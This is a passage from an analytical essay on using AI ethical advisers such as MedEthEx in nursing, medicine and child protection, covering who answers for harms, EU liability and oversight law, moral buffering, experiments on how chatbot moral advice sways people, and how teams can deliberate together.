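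- the person caused it or contributed to causing it, and
- the person already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

The person need not have done anything wrong. Kiener uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him, he would treat them with contempt. He owes them an account, even if it is only that he took every care and could not have stopped in time. Kiener supports this with a principle from the legal philosopher John Gardner: when people fail to do what they had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. The driver can no longer avoid hitting the child, so the next best thing includes answering to the parents.

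Kiener then applies the account to a self-driving car. Carol designed software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip less well in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes, which would not have happened without both the software and the tyres. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer to anyone hurt. Each can be fully responsible without being solely responsible, because one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. A smaller contribution may make the duty to answer less pressing, or mean that the injured person should approach someone else first, but it does not remove the duty.

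This helps the dead patient's husband, because neither the nurse nor the developers can dismiss his complaint by blaming the other. It is awkward for advisers, though, because Kiener exempts people whose work could have produced the harm but played no part in it. If the nurse had already decided to accept the refusal and only glanced at the screen, the developers may have contributed nothing to the death. Nobody could establish this afterwards unless she had written down her own view before looking at it.

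Other philosophers, including David Shoemaker, deny that the lorry driver is responsible, because the accident does not reflect his judgement. That objection has some force, since showing that he would be callous to walk away does not quite show that he is responsible. But it makes little difference to the parents, because he owes them an account either way. Kiener recognises the more practical difficulty of dealing with so many answerable people. The husband could receive a dozen honest but incomplete letters. The hospital is best placed to collect the answers and give him a single account, as long as it tells him who decided what.

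### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Answering for a harm differs from deserving blame for it. Bleher and Braun describe a case in which a system recommends surgery for a patient whose health makes it risky. The clinician disagrees but follows the recommendation because the system has always been right before, and the patient suffers serious harm. Bleher and Braun ask whether it would be fair to hold only the clinician accountable.

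Aristotle recognised two main excuses for a bad act, force and ignorance, but he did not excuse ignorance that was the person's own fault. This clinician saw the danger, so can't plead ignorance. The system's record was a reason to think again, but it was about patients in general, and the clinician was worried about this patient in particular. The clinician therefore deserves some blame. The developers may deserve blame too, if they should have made the system check for such risks, and the clinician's fault does not reduce theirs.

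Ignorance is usually a weaker excuse for following bad ethical advice than for following bad medical advice. A doctor often cannot tell that a blood test is faulty. But a nurse whom MedEthEx advises to try again to persuade a patient can see that he is exhausted and ask whether he has already heard the same arguments three times. When ethicists disagree about a dilemma, however, she is not to blame for following a defensible answer that later seems wrong. Blame should depend mainly on whether she entered the facts honestly, looked for anything the questions left out, and could give the patient a better reason than that the program recommended it.

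Aristotle's other excuse applies when an employer leaves staff no real choice. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to hold clinicians accountable for the consequences of a recommendation they could not decline. They adopt the phrase "responsibility choreography" for arrangements in which clinicians are blamed for decisions they no longer have the power to make. Few hospitals would forbid a nurse to depart from a program's advice, but a hospital might require a page of justification each time she did and nothing when she followed it. If she then followed bad advice on a busy night, the hospital would deserve much of the blame.

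Ignoring good advice can also be a fault. Omeljančiuk and colleagues hold that it is a professional failure to refuse, without justification, to use a tool when evidence shows that it reduces errors in a clinical task. The duty is to consult the tool, not to defer to it, because accuracy across many patients does not determine what is right for one of them.

A nurse is freer to reject a program's moral verdict than a doctor is to reject a reliable scan, because nobody can measure the accuracy of moral advice the way they can measure a scan's. She is less free to ignore the program's questions. If it asks whether medication might be affecting the patient, and she clicks past the question without checking, she is to blame for missing what she would have found. But if the program advises her to try again, and she talks to the patient and concludes that he understands his situation, she has done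 her job, even if a panel of ethicists would have sided with the program.

### Moral and legal responsibility

The law can compensate a harmed person without anyone accepting moral responsibility. Wallace imagines a wrongdoer who accepts the blame privately and pays the victim full compensation anonymously. The victim is no worse off financially, but Wallace thinks something is still missing because nobody has publicly admitted the wrong or faced censure for it. Legislators could also make a program legally liable, much as they treat a company as a person separate from its members. This might simplify claims, but it could also shield the developers, and the victim would be paid by something that cannot acknowledge the harm.

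The law can also require payment from someone who was not at fault. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, describes how the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends this approach to digital products. A claimant must show that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. For complex technology, courts can presume that the defect caused the harm, and makers have stronger duties to disclose evidence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring these rules into national law. In February 2025, the European Commission marked the AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal on claims that do depend on fault, for possible withdrawal because governments could not agree on it.

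Even under the revised rules, the patient's husband might struggle. He could perhaps show that MedEthEx was defective because it included no question about medication. He would find it much harder to show that its weighing of autonomy against survival was defective, because many ethicists would defend that weighing.

### Duties of oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent harm, and it places its main duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. Omeljančiuk and colleagues describe how it divides these duties. The provider, usually the developer, is responsible for the quality of the data, the accuracy of the system and its technical documentation. It must also design the system so that a person can oversee it. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, override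 that output and stop the system.

The deployer is normally the hospital, not the nurse. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the system's instructions for use and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. The Act does not regulate the nurse directly, but the hospital may choose her to oversee the system.

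These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists law enforcement among the uses that this date covers, so the date probably also covers a parole tool built with machine learning. For systems that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028.

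Omeljančiuk and colleagues object that a clinician has to answer for overseeing a system that other people designed and bought, and that she cannot check for herself. They also fear that a hospital could discourage her from overriding it, because a second opinion or another test takes time and money. Article 26 partly addresses the second objection, since a hospital that penalised staff for overriding a system would hardly have given them the authority or support it requires. The first is harder to address, because a nurse can understand a program's limits only as far as its developers know and disclose them.

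Czyszczoń asks whether Moor's four categories still help regulators, and concludes that they usefully separate passive machines from those that make decisions but say too little about who is responsible for a modern system. Czyszczoń would therefore also rate each system on three properties and match each of these to a type of legal duty:

- complexity, to duties of risk management
- autonomy, to duties of human oversight
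- predictability, to duties to make the system's workings interpretable and traceable

The combined rating, which Czyszczoń calls a Responsibility Index, is meant to show where responsibility is likely to be lacking. It is only a framework, because Czyszczoń doesn't set a level at which a system becomes too autonomous or too unpredictable. Czyszczoń also mistakenly writes that the Act classes most contemporary systems as high-risk, when the Act reserves that class for particular uses and products.

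The Act also fits poorly with Moor's categories, because it classifies systems mainly by their use, whereas Moor classifies them by how they handle ethics. A machine-learned parole score represents no duties and is at most an implicit ethical agent, yet it is probably high-risk under the Act. MedEthEx is an explicit ethical agent, but it would cause little concern on Czyszczoń's index because it is simple and predictable and has almost no autonomy. It might not be high-risk under the Act either, because a program that advises on whether to accept a patient's refusal is not obviously a medical device or one of the listed uses. A hospital could therefore have stricter legal duties when using software to read scans than when using a program to advise nurses on whether to press a dying patient to change their mind.

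Professional standards can cover some of what the Act leaves out, because they apply to the practitioner personally. The duties ProEthica extracted from the engineers' Case 24-2, for example, include verifying AI-generated designs and not certifying work beyond one's competence. A nurse under a similar standard would have to check the patient's state of mind herself before acting on MedEthEx's advice. If she lacked the competence to handle the dilemma, she would need to call a colleague or the ethics committee, because the program could not make up for that lack.

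## Does the advice improve or weaken practitioners' own judgement?

A nurse will check a patient's state of mind before acting on MedEthEx's advice only if she still regards the decision as hers. The program might help by raising a question she had overlooked, or it might make her feel that someone else has already made the moral judgement. No study has shown that an ethical adviser improves the decisions professionals make about real patients or clients. The nearest evidence concerns members of the public reading moral advice from chatbots, doctors working with a faulty classification of patients, and child protection workers using risk scores.

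### Moral buffering

Wallace's main worry is moral buffering, the way a tool can distance its user from the moral weight of a decision and from responsibility for it. The idea comes from military research. A bomber pilot never faces the people below and may feel less responsible for their deaths than a soldier who kills at close quarters. Social workers usually do meet the family, which lowers the risk, but Wallace thinks a tool can still come between them and the decision because it supplies both an assessment and a recommended action. Wallace describes seven ways in which this happens:

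| What the tool does | How it works in practice |
|---|---|
| Narrows what counts as relevant | Structured Decision Making counts signs of danger but not a family's strengths |
| Reduces the client to the data it needs | The printed New South Wales guide for reporting abuse is a checklist with no room for the family's story |
| Keeps that picture fixed | Most risk assessments have no expiry date, although people and their circumstances change |
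| Makes a moral judgement look technical | A probability hides the decision about which harms matter enough to act on |
| Leaves fewer decisions to make | The practitioner often gets one assessment and one action, with no alternatives to compare |
| Offers a way round responsibility | A Queensland practitioner summed up the attitude as "the tools made me do it" |
| Acquires moral authority | If a child is hurt after a worker overrides the tool, the override looks like a moral failure, even though the tool has an error rate too |

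The first of these also affects medicine. One health worker whom Wallace quotes described attending to a patient's heart risk because the computer was flashing it up, and not to immunisations, smear tests or housing forms. Later research gives some support to the second. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena and Sage, 2022) compared the scores from a widely used American risk assessment with the notes of the caseworkers who had filled it in, and found that the scores did not reflect the risk in the family described in the notes. This does not show which was right, but a colleague who saw only the score would have had a different view of the family from one who read the notes.

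Wallace considers the objection that this exaggerates the danger, since practitioners belong to professions with strong ethical commitments and have adopted plenty of other technology without losing sight of their clients. Wallace replies that buffering can develop gradually even in practitioners who still care, because a conscientious person can accept responsibility for everything she sees and still miss what the form left out. A few exceptional practitioners may resist it alone, but Wallace thinks most need help from colleagues.

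The reply explains how buffering could happen but not how often it does. Much of Wallace's direct evidence comes from one set of interviews with Queensland child protection workers, and it is mixed. Some workers relied on the tools and considered little else, while others knew they were making moral judgements. Wallace also accepts that the tools only add to an existing risk. A Scottish review of child deaths found that staff and managers who had no such tools still failed to act on information they had.

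An ethical adviser should narrow its user's view less than a risk score does, since it represents several duties and makes it obvious that the decision is a moral one. But it could also distance the user more from that decision, because a program like MedEthEx answers the moral question itself, whereas a risk score leaves it to the social worker.

### How far does a chatbot's moral advice move people?

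The first experiments used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody sacrifices one. In the "switch" version, somebody can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, somebody can stop the trolley by pushing a large stranger off a bridge. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing the stranger.

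For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT about the sacrifice two weeks after its release in 2022. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, although the questions differed only in wording. The researchers then recruited 1,851 US residents and gave each of them one version of the dilemma and one of six answers. They told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

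The advice moved people's judgements in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. Naming ChatGPT as the source made little difference. The analysis covers only the 767 people who could say afterwards what the advice had been and who had given it. This probably overstates the advice's influence on ordinary users, because people who barely read advice are unlikely to follow it.

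The participants also underestimated the effect of the advice. Eighty percent said they would have reached the same judgement without it, but they thought that only 67% of the other participants would have. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so people who had read opposite answers should on average have reported the same unaided opinion. Yet their reported opinions still differed in line with the advice.

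Telling people that their adviser is a machine therefore offers them little protection, and giving them its reasons may not help either. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), a later paper by the same researchers, reports an experiment in which participants who read advice with an argument followed it to the same extent as those who read advice without one.

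Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that AI advice with reasons swayed participants about as much as a unanimous group of six people did, and clearly more than AI advice without reasons. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 trolley-type dilemmas. Some participants answered during a video call with six people who were secretly working for the researchers and all gave the same scripted answer. Others heard a robotic voice, which they believed was an AI system, give an answer either alone or with a sentence or two of moral philosophy. On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answer went against what most people think right.

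The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper describes its measure confusingly. It takes its reference answers from a control group who heard no advice, yet it treats closeness to those answers as a sign of conformity. Perhaps the reference answers were the opposite of the control group's. The two experiments gave different results on whether reasons add to the advice's effect, but in neither did reasons make people more resistant to advice they would normally have rejected.

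*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice influenced their decisions much as an expert's did, but decisions based on negative emotions were harder to change. People with a stronger fear of being wrong were more likely to follow advice from either source. A nurse who consults an adviser because a case troubles her may well have that fear.

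### Does it matter who gives the advice?

People say it matters a good deal whether ethical advice comes from a person or an AI. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took 20 readers' dilemmas that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had answered in The Ethicist, his *New York Times* column, and had GPT-4 answer them too. Of the 642 people in the main experiment, one group saw only the dilemmas and chose which kind of adviser they would want. A second group read both answers with the sources named, and a third read both without knowing who had written which.

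| What participants saw | Preferred the human |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 72.6% |
| Both answers, with sources named | 53.2% |
| Both answers, with sources hidden | 46.3% |

Naming the source therefore cost GPT-4 about seven percentage points, far less than the reluctance people expressed before they had read anything.

An earlier part of the study is one of the few tests of machine moral advice to include people with relevant expertise. It asked academics who work on ethics, several clergy and a group of business students to judge the same kind of answers without knowing the source. The experts chose GPT-4's answer over Appiah's 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so the result is consistent with no preference. The comparison also measured which answer they found more useful, and nobody had to act on either.

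A study reported by Medical Economics found that people distrusted artificial moral advisers, especially those that gave utilitarian advice, which aims at the best outcome for the majority. Even participants who agreed with a machine's advice expected to disagree with it in future. These findings are compatible with the trolley experiments, which measured the influence of advice rather than trust in it. Someone can distrust a machine's moral advice and still shift towards it after reading it.

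Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, give some grounds for optimism about what people want from such advice. They measured the values of 121 people and showed them everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Each participant could choose among three chatbots:

- one that reasoned from the participant's values and recommended the option those values favoured
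- one that recommended the same option for other reasons
- one that reasoned from the participant's values but recommended the opposite

For advice, participants most often chose the chatbot that challenged them by appealing to their own values (40% of cases). It might tell someone who values her children above all that a higher salary would help her to care for them. This could improve judgement, because it challenges a person on grounds that she already accepts. Participants were warier of giving the chatbots more control. The share who wanted none of the chatbots rose from 12% for consultation to 38% when the chatbot would act on their behalf.

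These participants all judged short dilemmas, invented or borrowed, with no patient in front of them and no professional duty to anyone. An experienced nurse may have firmer views about refusals of treatment than most people have about trolley problems. She may also be tired and short of time, which would make a ready answer more tempting.

### Are professionals harder to mislead?

Doctors can be slow to notice that an AI system is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked practising doctors to decide whether to give a new drug to each of 60 imaginary patients. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in each group recovered if they got the drug and 20% if they did not. The doctors learned after each decision whether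 the patient had recovered, so they could have discovered the error.

The 105 doctors in the analysis had an average of 13 years' experience, but they generally trusted the labels and struggled to learn from the results. In a second experiment, the drug did nothing for anyone, and the doctors did not realise this either.

A doctor who believes a false label can produce results that seem to confirm it. Suppose she gives the drug to 25 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and only 15 of the 30 others. On average, 18.5 patients will recover in the first group (25 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.2) and 13.5 in the second (15 × 0.7 + 15 × 0.2). The first group seems to respond better only because more of its patients received the drug. To notice this, she has to compare the treated patients in one group with those in the other, and believing the labels gives her no reason to do so.

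The experiment did not involve ethics, and the doctors knew only each patient's label and outcome, but moral advice can mislead in the same way. A program might mark some refusals of treatment as doubtful, and a nurse might then try again only with those patients. When some of them change their minds, she may conclude that the program had detected real confusion. She will not find out whether some of the patients she left alone would have changed their minds too.

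### Child protection workers and risk scores

Better evidence about professionals at work comes from child protection hotlines in the United States, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Their screening tools predict risk but do not reason about duties, so studies of these tools can show how much professionals rely on a machine, but not whether ethical advice is good.

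Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced such a tool in August 2016. It gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records about the family. Above a certain level of risk, the screen labels an investigation "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against one. For a time, a technical fault fed wrong data into the calculation, so some scores on the screen were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

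| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score in the mandatory range, before the tool arrived | 58% |
| Correct score in the mandatory range, after it arrived | 71% |
| Labelled mandatory on the screen | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory only because of the fault | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Shown any other score of 11 to 15 | around 30% |

The tool changed which families the workers investigated, although the overall rate stayed at about 45%. But the workers did not follow it blindly. They rejected a third of the "mandatory" investigations, and they were good at noticing when a score was too low. They were less good at noticing when it was too high. Of the families wrongly labelled mandatory, more than half still had an investigator at the door. (Most of the errors were small, so many of these families would have had fairly high scores anyway.)

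De-Arteaga and colleagues think that the workers caught errors because they still had the call and the original records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. The lack of an explanation for the score may even have helped, since a neat summary of the data might have discouraged them from looking at the records.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports less reassuring findings from the same county. It cites research which found that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. Other research it cites found that the workers had been told very little about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable, and made a shared game of guessing what drove the scores. They still used their own judgement, but they had to use some of it to work out what the tool was doing.

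Neither account shows whether children were better off. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested this in a randomised trial of 4,681 children in a Colorado county over 17 months. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to review new reports. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years. A score of 20 meant a 48% chance of entering care. Using the score was voluntary, and the teams recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

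Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. A broader index of possible maltreatment, which combined six kinds of hospital visit, also fell slightly, a result just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance. The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who were being harmed and fewer of those who were not. They did not investigate more families overall or concentrate on those with high scores.

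The score summarised a family's past contact with the authorities but took no account of the new allegation. Notes of the teams' meetings suggest that the score helped because, with the history already summarised, they paid more attention to what it left out, such as who now lived in the home and what had changed. The gains were largest in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills also estimated that workers with the score would probably do better than the score alone.

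Here a narrow tool broadened its users' view, the reverse of what Wallace feared. But the conditions were favourable. The county had trained the workers with examples in which following the score would be a mistake, the team heard the whole allegation before anyone looked up the score, and everyone knew what the score left out. A hospital could copy these conditions for an ethical adviser, for instance by having the nurse describe the patient's reasons for refusing before she opens the program, but it would need a different measure of success.

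### Can staff catch a bad recommendation?

In *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* (*Nursing Ethics*, 2025), Byrnes and Robinson argue that clinical staff should not rely on ethical advice from AI, which they also consider not quite ready for use. Their first objection is that staff must be able to justify a decision to patients, families and colleagues, and a program cannot give them the right kind of explanation.

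One reported real case involved a 17-year-old boy, HIV-positive since birth, who began refusing his antiretroviral drugs while in hospital for a minor problem. He understood his illness well. The nurses were distressed by his refusal and the thought of forcing the drugs on him. The hospital's ethicist agreed that it can be right to force a single life-saving dose on a distressed patient. But this boy would have needed force twice a day, indefinitely, and the treatment could not work in the long run without his cooperation. The nurses could then explain to the family why this case was different.

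A program might also have recommended respecting the refusal. But according to Byrnes and Robinson, it could have shown the nurses only that autonomy outweighed the benefit to his health, without explaining why. They make this criticism of fuzzy maps such as METHAD and learned rules as well as sealed systems.

Byrnes and Robinson expect a learned rule to be so complex that it is nearly incomprehensible, but the rule MedEthEx learned has four short clauses. A nurse can see from them that a doubtful refusal and some avoidable harm are enough to justify trying again to change the patient's mind, but not why. The only explanation is that ethicists judged the training cases that way, so the deeper part of the objection, that the rule doesn't give reasons, still holds. GenEth does a little better because it can show her the training case behind a clause.

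Even without a full explanation, a readable rule helps staff see when to ignore it. MedEthEx's clauses contain nothing about force or whether the treatment needs the patient's cooperation, so anyone who read the rule would know it was not made for this boy. METHAD's list of questions would reveal much the same gap.

Byrnes and Robinson liken a chatbot that supplies the missing explanation to an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to play golf, then searches online for respectable reasons to give the patient. Other doctors may have had those reasons, but they are not why he recommended the operation. This is a strong argument against using a chatbot's explanation to understand another program's recommendation, but a weaker one against using the explanation to think about the patient. "He would need force twice a day" is a good reason whatever produced it, and the nurses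 can check it.

The second objection is a dilemma about authority. Byrnes and Robinson think staff who are free to ignore the advice will follow it only when they already agree, so there is little point in asking for it. If staff have to follow it, nobody can stop a bad recommendation. A hospital could employ ethicists to check the advice, but the main attraction of the program was not having to pay them. Human ethicists avoid the dilemma because staff can argue with them, correct misunderstandings and reach a shared decision.

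The experiments count against the first half of this dilemma, because participants in the trolley studies were free to ignore what they read and it still changed their minds. This makes the second half more worrying, since advice can influence people without any official authority, and a right to override it protects patients only if staff notice when they should use it. Authority also comes in degrees. Allegheny's "mandatory" label made overriding harder, but workers still did it a third of the time.

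Nobody had explained the score to those workers, but they caught its errors because they had other information to compare it with. Likewise, a nurse can check a program's facts against what she knows about the patient. If the program has the facts right but weighs them badly, she can check its advice only against her own moral judgement, and she probably consulted the program because she was unsure of that judgement. Byrnes and Robinson's argument is most persuasive in this kind of case, and giving her a readable rule only partly answers it.

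### Loss of moral skill

Staff who rely on their own moral judgement to catch bad recommendations need to keep that judgement in practice. The IEAI, an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, has warned that relying on machines for ethical decisions could in the long term weaken people's ability to reflect and decide for themselves. This fear is reasonable but has not yet been confirmed. Weakened judgement also differs from moral buffering, because a nurse can feel no responsibility for a decision and still be able to make it well, and vice versa.

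How much skill a program puts at risk depends on which parts of the work it takes over. MedEthEx weighs the duties but leaves its user to assess the patient's state of mind. Truth-Teller also leaves the weighing to its user. A chatbot that receives a full description of a case and returns a reasoned verdict could take over nearly all of the work.

The child protection studies do not show whether the advice improves or weakens practitioners' own judgement. In Colorado, the same teams handled families with and without scores throughout the trial, so they kept practising unaided. In Allegheny, De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired after the tool was introduced would spot its mistakes as well as colleagues who had learned to read the records without it, but their data ended in December 2017, too early to tell.

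A hospital that introduced an ethical adviser could test its effect on nurses' judgement. After a year or two, the hospital could withdraw the program for a few weeks and give the same unfamiliar cases to its own nurses and to nurses at a similar hospital that had never used one. The comparison should focus on what the nurses notice and how well they explain their decisions. The results for newly qualified nurses would matter most, because they might never have developed their own judgement in the first place.

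## How should professional teams use the advice?

A nurse who is unsure of her moral judgement can ask her colleagues what they think of a program's advice. Wallace's last two chapters recommend this approach for all structured tools, with practitioners discussing difficult cases together, treating the tool's assessment as one contribution, and making the decision themselves. But organisations adopted these tools because practitioners' judgement was often poor, so Wallace first has to explain what kind of judgement a team could rely on.

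### Why not rely on the wisest practitioner?

Writers on medicine and social work often describe good professional judgement as phronesis, Aristotle's term for the practical wisdom to see what a particular situation requires and to do it. The description fits an experienced doctor who adapts general knowledge to one patient and notices what a form leaves out. Wallace rejects both a stronger and a weaker version of this idea, and thinks these writers conflate the two.

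On the stronger version, the wise person always judges rightly, because she has every virtue of character as well as insight. Wallace objects that nobody could hold such a person to account. When two experts disagree about taking a baby into care, their colleagues need to know which of them is wise, but on this view only another wise person could tell. Parents and new staff could contribute little except information.

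On the weaker version, the wise practitioner is usually but not always right, so others may question her, and her authority rests on her record. Wallace points out in a footnote that this kind of authority passes to whoever or whatever is more reliable, which will often be a tool. A team that follows its senior social worker only because she is usually right should switch to the risk score once the score is right more often. This argument is good for predictions but matters less for moral verdicts, which leave no comparable record of who was right.

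### Deciding together

Wallace prefers politike, the practical wisdom that Aristotle thought public affairs require. Aristotle wrote that politike and phronesis are the same state of mind but differ in essence. Translators disagree about how large a difference he meant, and Wallace takes it to be large. Phronesis belongs to exceptional individuals, whereas politike needs only decent people who care about the community, deliberate together, and act through laws, organised activities and tools. Aristotle thought many people judge music and poetry better than a few do, because each appreciates a different part. Wallace expects people who deliberate in this way to reach "good enough" decisions, which they can justify in the circumstances and revise later.

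Colleagues can give each other courage as well as information. Wallace mentions two English child protection workers who did not visit a child at risk because they were afraid of catching scabies. Neither told a supervisor, so nobody went, and the child died. If they had been able to admit their fear to a colleague, somebody else might have gone.

Wallace calls the everyday version of politike collaborative practice. It begins when at least two practitioners agree to work this way, and it needs no approval from management. They then do four things:

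1. They build an "ethical microclimate", a small circle in which they can admit doubts about their cases and about how they use the tool.
2. They deliberate about what the case requires, and check whether an apparent ethical conflict is really about workload or personalities.
3. They use proven tools to improve their judgement, relying on the tool for long-range predictions and on their own observation for how the client is now. They ask whether each assessment is appropriate, thorough, fair and likely to promote the client's wellbeing.
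4. They seek the group's agreement before they depart from the organisation's rules.

One worker in Queensland secretly kept visiting families after the department had closed their cases, because she thought it had closed them too soon. If her colleagues had discussed the visits and agreed with her, she would have had a better defence than her own conviction. Or they might have persuaded her that another family needed the time more.

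Wallace also suggests that every tool should come with a sheet setting out its values, like its technical specifications sheet. The one for MedEthEx could be very short. It would state, for example, that the program leaves out justice and always accepts a fully autonomous refusal. A team that had read it would know which considerations it had to supply itself.

Wallace's main example of politike at work is a neonatal intensive care unit in the Netherlands. Doctors there used to decide whether to go on treating a baby who might well die, and they rarely included the nurses. Staff felt powerless and guilty, particularly when a doctor changed the plan without warning. The unit then began to hold a meeting every two weeks, with extra ones when necessary. A facilitator from outside the unit chairs it, everyone who cares for the baby can speak, and the group follows a set procedure for analysing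 the dilemma. The treating doctor still makes the final decision. But doctors have become more likely to keep to what the meeting agreed, and nurses find the decisions easier to explain to parents. (The unit had still to find a proper place for the parents themselves.)

The unit's procedures organise the discussion and record its result, but they do not recommend an answer. The example therefore supports using structured aids in deliberation, but it does not show how a team would cope with a program that gives verdicts.

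### Time, hierarchy and groupthink

A fortnightly meeting may suit a baby whose condition changes over weeks, but a transplant surgeon deciding at 3 a.m. cannot wait for one. Child protection workers spend much of the day visiting families or in court, and their teams change so often that people hesitate to build working relationships. When Ebony's case moved to a new office, it went to a worker who already had 60 other cases. If four colleagues met for 20 minutes on each of those 60 cases, one worker's caseload would take 80 hours of staff time.

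Wallace suggests that practitioners discuss cases during shift handovers and case reviews, set aside a regular hour for discussion, and go over past cases when nobody is waiting for a decision. Most teams will still have to choose which cases to discuss. A program could help by flagging those in which moral considerations conflict. This would probably save more time than giving a verdict on each case.

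Hierarchy is harder to deal with. Wallace lets the treating doctor keep the final decision, so the legal position need not change, but a junior nurse may say nothing once the consultant has spoken. The surgeon Atul Gawande reported that nurses felt more able to speak up about problems when members of the operating team had introduced themselves and mentioned their concerns beforehand. A program could also help a nervous nurse, who may find it easier to read out its question about whether morphine is affecting the patient than to tell a consultant "I think you have misjudged her". But a consultant could just as easily use a favourable verdict from the program to end the discussion.

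Groupthink occurs when members of a group keep their doubts to themselves to avoid conflict. Wallace replies that the evidence for it is mixed, that staff turnover brings in people who have not yet absorbed the group's habits, and that individuals are biased too. In one study, experienced judges rolled loaded dice before suggesting a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a nine tended to suggest eight months, while those who rolled a three tended to suggest five.

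The last reply is true, but a group corrects its members' mistakes only if they make different ones. Suppose that a case has a right answer and that each of five colleagues, judging independently, has a 70% chance of finding it. The chance that a majority is right is

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

or 84%. (This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem.) Now suppose that all five first read the verdict of a program that is right 75% of the time, and defer to it. Each of them now does better than before, at 75% instead of 70%, but the group does worse, at 75% instead of 84%.

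Real colleagues share much of their training, so they gain less from voting than this, and some moral questions may have no single right answer. Still, the remedy takes almost no effort. Everyone should write down a view before anyone opens the program, much as the Colorado child protection teams heard the whole allegation before they looked up the score.

### Guidance without advice

Many health professionals in the Netherlands already discuss ethics without expert verdicts. *Developing a 'moral compass tool' based on moral case deliberations* (Hartman, Metselaar and colleagues, 2019) describes sessions in which about eight to twelve practitioners spend one or two hours on a real case that one of them has found morally difficult. A trained facilitator keeps the group to the moral question and helps members examine how they reached their views. The facilitator gives no advice about the case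 and need not be an expert on its subject.

Many groups use the dilemma method, a ten-step process that sets out two mutually exclusive courses of action. According to *Fostering moral reflectivity in community pharmacists through moral case deliberation*, the group first forms a picture of the situation, then judges it, and then makes a decision. Its members may reach a consensus but do not have to. *Navigating Ethical Challenges in CAR-T Treatment*, a paper on a form of cancer therapy, recommends also meeting after the event to ease lingering doubts and learn for next time.

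Wallace holds that a team's decision gets its moral authority from agreement, whereas a moral case deliberation can succeed even if the members still disagree. This makes moral case deliberation less prone to groupthink, because nobody has to give way for the meeting to succeed. But a doctor still has to treat the patient the next morning, and gets less support from a divided meeting.

Participants report that the sessions improve their understanding, cooperation and moral competence, though these are mostly their own impressions. Each session takes 8 to 24 hours of staff time, and the lessons tend not to reach staff who did not attend. A large Dutch care organisation therefore asked Hartman and colleagues for something staff could use without arranging a meeting. They produced a "moral compass" based on a series of sessions about clients' autonomy. It starts from a situation the user is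 facing and prompts the user to question familiar ideas and routines, consider how others see the matter, and take account of the details. Its designers meant it to complement the meetings.

Software could play a similar role. *Metacognitive Agents for Ethical Decision Support* (Kennedy, 2022) outlines an explicit ethical agent whose output would be "questions, critiques and explanations". In one mode, it would recommend options. In another, which Kennedy calls option critique, the user would propose a course of action with reasons, and the program would check it against stated norms and prompt the user about anything that seems to be missing. Kennedy aims to help people and organisations whose actions fall short of their own values, such as a company that promises to respect its staff but ignores bullying. The paper is a research plan and does not report a working adviser.

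*Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* describes a related proposal by Lara and Deckers for a Socratic assistant. The assistant would ask questions, provide information and point out flaws in the user's argument, without being committed to any ethical position.

Probably no such program could be neutral. "Could she be frightened?" encourages the team to try again to change a patient's mind, while "How often has she already told you?" encourages them to accept her refusal. Designers must choose the questions, and their values may be harder to see in a list of questions than in MedEthEx's four clauses. Kennedy's design is better in this respect because it works from stated norms. Even so, a slanted question usually does less damage than a slanted verdict, since the team can answer it and move on.

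### One patient, three kinds of help

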